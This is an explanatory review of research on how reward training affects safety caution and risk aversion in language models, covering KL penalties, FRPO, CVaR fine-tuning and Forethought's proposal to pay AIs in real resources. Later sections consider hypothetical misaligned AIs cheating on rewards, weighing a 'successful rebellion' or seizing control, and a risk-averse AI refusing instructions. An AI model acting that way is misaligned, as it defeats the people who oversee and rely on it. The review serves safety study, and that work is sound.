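Cho and colleagues measured models' safety caution before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They trained three models and obtained three more from other projects, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They also tested two models that other groups had trained with supervised fine-tuning.

Each model answered 1,418 prompts from five collections, which covered hate speech, polarizing topics, physical safety, harmful questions and a broad mix of adversarial requests. The broad adversarial collection supplied 1,000 of the prompts. One automatic classifier labeled each answer as harmful or not, and another rated its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

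On average, reinforcement learning reduced the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1) and left the 0-to-4 rating almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning increased the share by 24.8 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with checked answers preserves safety.

The results for individual models are less reassuring. The table below combines the five collections, weighting each by its number of prompts.

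| Starting model | Later training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
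| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before training. The instruction-tuned models were the most cautious before training, and all three runs that started with them produced slightly more harmful answers. The increase after code training is small enough to be due to chance, but for the 32-billion-parameter model, harmful answers to the 1,000 adversarial requests rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is well outside the reported sampling error.

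The KL penalty was too weak to explain why the losses were this small. In Cho and colleagues' own runs, its coefficient, beta, was 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, one more correct answer would offset the penalty for 10,000 nats of divergence in the 7-billion-parameter models and 1,000 nats in the larger one.

A better explanation is that the reward depended only on correct answers to mathematics problems, so it gave the model no reason to comply with harmful requests. This fits Cho and colleagues' theory that safety doesn't drift when it is independent of correctness. A reward for profit would violate that independence assumption, as would a reward for finishing tasks quickly if asking for confirmation takes time.

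The researchers also used early stopping, and their largest model changed little. Its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems and from 13.3% to 16.7% on a harder competition. The two supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3% on the same competition, and they had also learned from different data. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning reduces safety more than reinforcement learning does for the same gain in ability.

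One run from another project gives better evidence for Cho and colleagues' conclusion. Reinforcement learning raised the base Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy on the 500 math problems from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its share of harmful answers rose by only 2.6 percentage points. A large gain in mathematical ability evidently doesn't have to remove much safety caution, though this model had less caution to begin with than the instruction-tuned ones.

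### Safety at different distances from the starting model

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how safety changes as a model moves away from a cautious starting point. They first used GRPO to train Mistral and several sizes of Qwen2.5 to respond safely to harmful prompts. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on these models with grade-school mathematics, without a KL penalty, using a range of learning rates and training lengths.

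Safety fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, though it fell less in larger models. Helpfulness also fell and nearly collapsed at a divergence of around 0.3 nats per token. Most of a further 48 runs with Mistral, which included general instructions as well as mathematics, ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token.

For a 400-token answer, that range corresponds to about 8 to 120 nats. About 3 nats can be enough to remove a cautious habit completely, so even the run with the least divergence had enough to remove one. Safety nevertheless declined gradually, which suggests that most of the divergence came from other changes, such as wording and format.

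In these runs, safety fell as divergence rose, but this does not show that limiting divergence would have preserved safety. A higher learning rate may increase divergence and separately reduce safety. Testing the penalty would require otherwise identical runs at several values of beta.

How a model was trained to be cautious also affected how long the caution lasted. Sabbaghi and colleagues developed a version of GRPO called fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), which replaces the average reward in safety training with the pessimistic entropic value, -lambda × log E[exp(-reward / lambda)]. Lambda is separate from the penalty strength, beta. The formula averages exp(-reward / lambda) over the model's own responses to a prompt, so occasional bad responses lower the value sharply. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, for a reward of 1, and complies the other 5%,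 for a reward of 0. Its average reward is 0.95, but its entropic value at lambda = 0.2 is about 0.58.

Sabbaghi and colleagues derive this objective by assuming that later fine-tuning could lead to the worst policy within a fixed KL divergence of the current one. They estimate the best lambda as the standard deviation of the rewards divided by the square root of twice that divergence. In their safety experiments, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 0.35, and 0.2 worked well.

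Models trained with FRPO and ordinary GRPO were about equally safe at first, but the FRPO models stayed safer after later training on mathematics or general instructions. They learned the new material about as well as the GRPO models, so they didn't stay safer just by learning less. The researchers also tested the idea on mathematical ability by training models on mathematics and then fine-tuning them on code.

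| First stage | Mathematics before code training | Mathematics after | Coding after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, lambda = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |

Two models with the same initial scores can therefore lose very different amounts of caution in later training. A developer who tests a reference model only before fine-tuning can't tell how durable its caution is.

One of Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments used reinforcement learning in the second stage as well. They fine-tuned safety-trained Mistral models with GRPO on 15,000 prompts, using a reward model that scored helpfulness. They adjusted beta so that every model ended at roughly the same KL divergence from its own starting point. This setup comes closest to that of a developer who fine-tunes a cautious reference for reward under a KL penalty.

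All the models became less safe. Those trained with a smaller lambda kept more of their safety but gained slightly less helpfulness. Because the models had about the same KL divergence, that alone can't have determined how much caution each one lost. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute part of the decline to longer answers, which made the models' harmful responses more detailed. The safety score may therefore have fallen even where a model was no more willing to comply.

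The experiment compared different starting models at one divergence, so it doesn't show how safety depends on beta. A separate test varied beta in the first stage, when the models were learning to be safe. A weaker penalty in that stage led to better safety after later fine-tuning, provided the first stage hadn't damaged helpfulness. This suggests that a developer could use a fairly weak penalty while training a model to be cautious and a stronger one afterward, although Sabbaghi and colleagues didn't test that combination.

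The researchers also had the safety-trained models write new answers to 5% of the safety prompts and mixed these answers into the mathematics data, which helped preserve safety. With this mixture, FRPO preserved safety better than the GRPO versions they compared it with. A developer could do the same with questions about gambles, as long as the reference policy answers them cautiously.

### An experiment on gambles

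Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 is closer to risk-neutral on a small gamble than the older GPT-4.1. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of risk aversion in large models. More reward training could have caused the difference, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

A direct test would start with a model that reliably makes risk-averse choices, such as one of Dhoot and colleagues' character-trained Gemma models or a model trained using Wang and colleagues' DPO method with a risk-averse target. The developer would then train copies of this model to maximize average payout at several values of beta, including zero, while keeping the reference fixed. The runs should continue until the policy stops changing, because a short run can leave the model cautious at any beta.

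In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) adjusted the internal signals of Google's Gemma-2-9B rather than fine-tuning it, but their methods are also useful for measuring the results of fine-tuning. In one test, the model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters directly from its output. These probabilities give the log-odds of the risky option without the noise of repeated sampling.

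They used four choices that psychologists have long used to study attitudes to gains and losses. These choices would also work well for testing the KL penalty. The last column shows what the formula for pi* predicts with a reward of 1 per $1,000 and beta = 0.1.

| Risky option | Sure option | Risky option's advantage in average payout | Predicted shift in log-odds of the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
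| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | $200 | +2 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $0 | 0 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | -$200 | -2 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | $0 | 0 |

The formula predicts that the log-odds will rise for one choice, fall by the same amount for another and stay the same for the other two. If training made the model generally bolder, the log-odds would rise for all four. Halving beta should double the shifts in the first and third rows and leave the other two at zero.

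Reading the letter probabilities works only if the model answers immediately. A model that reasons first may be almost certain of its answer by the time it writes the letter, even if it would reach a different answer on another attempt. With such a model, the researchers would have to sample complete responses, and about 200 per question would be enough to distinguish a 5% chance of gambling from a 12.5% chance.

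Zhu and colleagues also mapped the model's preferences over gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. The model repeatedly chose between two gambles, and the researchers kept the winner and replaced the loser with a new random gamble. Over 3,000 choices, the gambles the model preferred appeared more often among the winners. This map showed finer gradations than one based on stated certainty equivalents, the sure amounts the model said it would accept in place of each gamble. This is a reason to measure choices as well as stated amounts.

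The test also needs questions that don't appear in training. Some should use new wording or much larger stakes, and others should involve non-financial risks. Wang and colleagues' DPO training changed lottery choices far more than answers about other risks, and reward training could do the same. If choices on the trained lotteries shift as predicted but answers to the new questions don't, the formula would describe the training correctly but be of little use for predicting how the model behaves elsewhere.

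A first test should cost fairly little, and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters would be large enough for it. Wang and colleagues trained their models with low-rank adapters, which update only a small set of added weights, and generated 20,000 lottery questions automatically.

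## Does it work better to put risk aversion into the reward?

In theory, putting risk aversion into the reward works better. If the reward is the reference policy's utility of money instead of money itself, training strengthens the policy's risk aversion even when the KL penalty is weak. But most training tasks don't pay out money. One proposal is to pay the AI in a way that makes ordinary rewards favor risk aversion too, though its proponents report no tests. Training on a model's worst responses has more experimental support, but it addresses a different kind of risk.

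### Rewarding utility instead of money

Let the reward for an outcome be c × u(outcome), where u is the reference's utility function and c is the reward per unit of utility. The difference in expected reward between two options is then c times their difference in expected utility. Dividing this by beta and adding it to the reference's log-odds gives

log-odds under pi* = (kappa + c / beta) × (E[u(risky)] - E[u(safe)])

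Both parts of the blended utility now have the same shape, so training does not change the attitude to risk. It only raises the choice sensitivity from kappa to kappa + c / beta.

The table compares the two rewards on the choice between $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. As before, the reference has CARA utility with alpha = 0.01 and a kappa of 216. The money reward is 1 per $100, and c is 1, so the first dollar earns almost the same reward under both.

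| Penalty strength | Chance of gambling, reward is money | Chance of gambling, reward is CARA utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5% | 5% |
| beta = 0.1 | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| beta = 0.02 | 89% | 2.6% |
| beta = 0.01 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

With the utility reward, the policy's certainty equivalent for the coin flip stays at $38 at every penalty strength. The policy also more often accepts gambles that a CARA agent should accept. When the sure amount is $37, the reference flips the coin 81% of the time, compared with about 90% for the policy trained at beta = 0.01. Repeatedly resetting the reference gradually removes risk aversion under a money reward, but under the utility reward each reset adds c / beta to the choice sensitivity.

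The KL penalty can even work against risk aversion if the reference isn't risk-averse. Suppose a risk-neutral reference's log-odds of gambling rise by 0.1 for every extra dollar of average payout, so it takes the coin flip over the $40 73% of the time. Training on CARA utility at beta = 0.01 lowers this to 41%. But when the choice is between $500 and a coin flip for $10,000, the reference's log-odds of gambling are 450, and the reward lowers them by only 49, because CARA utility has an upper limit while the reference's log-odds keep rising with the average payout. Reversing that choice takes a beta below about 0.001, and for a coin flip for $1 million it takes a beta below about 0.00001. A developer starting from such a model would want almost no penalty on questions about gambles, whereas the example-specific penalties are stronger on risky examples.

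Existing wealth is easier to handle because a CARA agent's choices don't depend on it. The developer can compute utility from each choice's winnings alone, without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has. This also avoids the flat part of the CARA curve, where the options would get nearly the same reward.

Forethought suggests a more direct method, resource lottery training. The developer offers the AI a choice between real lotteries and trains it to pick the one with the higher expected CARA utility. The developer then runs that lottery and lets the AI spend the winnings, subject to safety checks. If a correct pick earns a reward of 1 and a wrong pick earns 0, training raises the log-odds of the correct pick by 1 / beta on every question, even when the two options are almost equally good.

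Some evidence suggests that models can learn risk-averse preferences. Wang and colleagues' DPO training toward CARA targets worked well on new lottery questions, and Forethought cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which one pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o make risk-averse choices and describe itself as risk-averse. But lottery questions can make up only a fraction of training, and Forethought acknowledges that the rest may reward a different attitude to risk and undo what the model learned. The method also requires the developer to know what probabilities the AI assigns to the outcomes, so the AI might learn to be risk-averse when the odds are known, as in roulette, but not when they are unclear.

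### Paying the AI according to its reward

In the same report, Thornley and MacAskill propose payment-augmented reinforcement learning (PARL) to address these problems. The developer leaves the training tasks and their rewards unchanged, pays the AI in real resources such as money, and shows it how much it has earned. The developer sizes the payments so that the AI's expected CARA utility rises linearly with its expected reward.

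In the simplest case, the AI starts with nothing, takes one step and earns a reward r, which is at least 0 and below 1. Setting the utility of the payment w equal to the reward gives the payment rule:

1 - exp(-alpha w) = r

w = -ln(1 - r) / alpha

With alpha = 0.01, a reward of 0.5 pays $69, a reward of 0.9 pays $230 and a reward of 0.99 pays $461. Payments have to grow faster than rewards because each extra dollar adds less utility.

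Suppose one way of doing a task always earns a reward of 0.5, while another earns 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first earns more reward on average, 0.5 against 0.45, so training favors it. But the first pays only $69, while the second pays $115 on average. An AI that was risk-neutral about money would choose the second and earn less reward on average. A CARA agent with alpha = 0.01 would choose the first.

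The general rule in Forethought's appendix covers many steps and existing wealth. Without discounting, it is

payment = (1 / alpha) × ln(1 / [1 - (r / c) × exp(alpha × A)])

where A is the money the AI already has. (The appendix writes 1/c as beta, but that beta is a scale factor and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Setting A to 0 and c to 1 gives the simple rule. If the AI then earns a reward of 0.3 twice, it receives $36 for the first and $56 for the second. The total of about $92 is what the simple rule pays for a single reward of 0.6, so the AI's utility still equals its total reward. Negative rewards lead to fines.

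The logarithm is defined only if (r / c) × exp(alpha × A) is below 1. An AI that already has $500 can gain at most 0.0067 of utility, so at c = 1 no payment can give it the utility needed for a reward of 0.5. Forethought solves this by capping rewards and wealth and choosing a suitable scale, which here means a larger c.

PARL doesn't require the developer to know the AI's probabilities, because the payments depend only on the rewards the AI actually earns. But PARL needs tasks with more than two possible total rewards. For pass/fail tasks, Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success, since a risk-neutral AI would bet more readily than a risk-averse one.

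Forethought derives the payment rule but reports no experiment with it. The biggest uncertainty is whether the AI would come to care about the payments in the intended way. The payments aren't part of the reward, so the same response earns the same reward with or without them. An AI that ignores its pay and cares only about completing the task can therefore do just as well in training as a risk-averse one. PARL selects against AIs that care about money in the wrong way, like the risk-neutral one in the example, but it doesn't make an indifferent AI care about money.

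Forethought expects AIs to care about money and computing power because these help with almost any goal. It therefore recommends real resources over points, which an AI might value separately from its other goals. If an AI wanted only paperclips, valued each one equally and could buy them at a constant price, it would be risk-neutral about money and would lose reward under PARL. Forethought conjectures that training would change what such an AI wants rather than make it irrational or mistaken about prices, which would hurt its performance elsewhere.

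A flawed reward is still a problem, since PARL also pays the AI when it earns reward by cheating. Forethought argues that cheating is compatible with risk aversion in principle, but wants researchers to test whether learning to cheat makes AIs less risk-averse.

### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, change which responses count in training. Their method, Risk-Averse RLHF, is based on CVaR, the average result over the worst fraction of cases. (They call this fraction alpha, but it is written q here to avoid confusion with CARA.) The program generates a batch of responses, keeps those with the lowest rewards and updates the model to increase the average of

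reward - beta × log[pi(y) / pi_ref(y)]

over the responses it kept. The KL penalty therefore stays in the objective, and a controller adjusts beta toward a target divergence. Training starts with the full batch, so that the model also learns from good responses, and gradually shrinks the selection to the fraction q.

The researchers trained GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to continue movie reviews positively and two sets of online text without toxicity. The reference was a copy of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic examples. The table shows average scores on the hardest prompts, and higher is better. Quark is an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behavior, and its results come from a larger version of GPT-2.

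| Model | Movie reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | -2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuned reference | -2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | -2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | -1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF | -0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-Averse RLHF scored highest on all three tasks. Its lead over ordinary RLHF is clear on the two toxicity tasks but less certain on movie reviews, where the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.51 for Risk-Averse RLHF and 0.37 for ordinary RLHF. Its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on positive reviews rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4. With the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the score on the hardest reviews rose from -1.51 to -1.11, but this was a single run, and the reference was a fine-tuned GPT-2 because of memory limits.

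The method compares responses to different prompts, so it mostly selects responses to hard prompts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead apply CVaR to the possible responses to each prompt. They also train a single model that lets the user choose q after training. For each prompt, the objective is the CVaR of

G(y) = r(y) - beta × log[pi(y) / pi_ref(y)]

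averaged over prompts and over values of q. To estimate it, they use the identity

CVaR of G = maximum over t of {t - (1 / q) × E[max(t - G, 0)]}

The best t is the threshold that separates the worst fraction q of results from the rest. A small second network learns to predict this threshold while the language model learns to improve those below it.

They trained Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, with q at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. The safety score is the negative of a harmfulness score, and the review score is the average probability that a classifier gives to positive sentiment. The "matched" models are separate Risk-Averse RLHF models, one for each tested value of q.

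| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | -2.83 | -2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Told its risk level in the prompt, untrained | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, q = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, q = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, matched | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
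| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performs nearly as well as the matched ones, with about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a single fixed model. An adjustable q seems more useful for reviews than for safety. The model trained at q = 0.1 loses almost nothing on the broader safety measure, but it scores 0.79 instead of 0.91 on reviews. However, the review scores varied considerably, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3 for the trained models.

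When Gemma 4 31B judged the answers to the safety prompts, it preferred the matched models to the adjustable one 52% to 56% of the time, so the results don't depend entirely on the scoring model used in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation and that developers have no established way to choose q.

### Why this doesn't teach a model to prefer safe gambles

If the model can represent any policy and each response has a fixed reward, the ordinary optimum, pi*, is also the best policy for Liu and colleagues' CVaR objective at every q. This follows from the formula for pi* and is not a published finding. Under pi*, G equals beta × log Z for every response, so its average over the worst cases equals its overall average. Any other policy gives G a lower overall average, and the average over the worst cases can't be higher than the overall average.

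The choice of q can still affect a real model, which may be unable to represent pi* or may stop training before reaching it. This is probably why the models in the experiments differed. CVaR training therefore changes how reliably a model avoids bad responses more than it changes the policy the model is trained toward.

If the reward measures toxicity, "take the $40" and "flip the coin" are equally harmless, so training doesn't push the model toward either one. If the reward is the average payout, the fully trained policy still gambles 12.5% of the time at beta = 0.1, regardless of q. Without the KL penalty, CVaR training would favor gambling, because the responses that take the $40 would have the lowest rewards. Pessimistic reward ensembles have a similar limitation.

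The result is different if the reward is the actual payout, because the reward then depends on whether the coin flip wins. At q = 0.2, the coin flip has a CVaR of zero, and the policy gambles only 0.1% of the time at beta = 0.1. This is real risk aversion, but it is cruder than CARA. An agent that maximizes CVaR at q = 0.2 would choose a sure $5 over a 75% chance of $600, while a CARA agent with alpha = 0.01 would take the gamble. But the CVaR agent would give up a sure $500 for a 90% chance of any prize above $1,000, which the CARA agent would refuse however large the prize. CVaR would therefore offer little protection against an AI that was 90% sure it could seize control.

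### Would risk-averse AIs be less useful?

Critics of Forethought's proposal argue that ambitious work, such as running a large company or trying to solve a hard research problem, requires an AI to risk some of the resources it controls. They also argue that an AI motivated by payment will only do work as good as the developers can measure, which is a serious problem for safety research.

Forethought replies to the first objection that the AI would be risk-averse about its own resources, not its employer's. Hedge funds already pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to act closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money, and PARL's payment rule can do the same. Suppose a company counts $1 million of profit as a reward of 1, and the AI can choose a sure profit of $400,000 or a coin flip for $900,000 or nothing. The sure profit pays the AI $51, and the coin flip pays it $230 or nothing.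 A CARA agent with alpha = 0.01 has an expected utility of 0.40 from the sure profit and 0.45 from the coin flip, so it takes the coin flip, which is also better for the company on average.

This becomes harder as the range of possible profits grows, because all of them have to fit within the limit on the AI's utility. If the scheme covers profits up to $1 trillion, the first $1 million adds only one millionth of a unit of utility and pays the AI about a hundredth of a cent. An ideal CARA agent would still choose correctly, but a noisy one with kappa = 216 would choose almost at random. Forethought notes that small differences in utility describe preferences between gambles and don't imply that the AI will work less hard. It suggests training AIs to make the same effort at any level of wealth, but this doesn't address the noise in their choices.

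Risk aversion could make a misaligned AI more useful for work that developers can check. Suppose proving a safety-related conjecture would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Forethought calculates that a risk-neutral AI would need almost 2% of the universe to make the work worthwhile, while a CARA agent with alpha = 0.01 would need $1.99.

For work that is hard to check, Forethought suggests paying the AI later, once people can judge the results. If good alignment research would eliminate the AI's 50% chance of a successful rebellion, $394 is enough, the same amount that buys its cooperation at a 51% chance of payment. The amount rises to about $633 if the AI has to wait five years and discounts the future at 10% a year. Developers could also audit parts of the work in depth or have another AI argue against it.

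These methods work only if the AI thinks good work is more likely to be paid than bad work is to succeed, either by passing as good or by enabling a rebellion. If the AI thinks bad work has a 30% chance of passing as good and an independent 30% chance of enabling a rebellion, good work must offer more than a 51% chance of payment. Deferred payment therefore partly answers the critics. People don't have to judge the work immediately, but the AI must still expect them to be able to judge it eventually.

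Forethought concedes that risk aversion could make some AIs much less useful. An AI that cares about safety research for its own sake, and is risk-averse about how much of it exists, might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe that ended all such research. Payment helps if the AI expects it could still spend the money after the catastrophe. If the AI thought there was a 90% chance it could, it would tolerate instructions that made the catastrophe about 10 times as likely, but it would need a 99.9% chance to tolerate a 1,000-fold increase. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with goals such as maximizing welfare without constraints, and considers it a better fit for AIs that mainly follow instructions within set limits.
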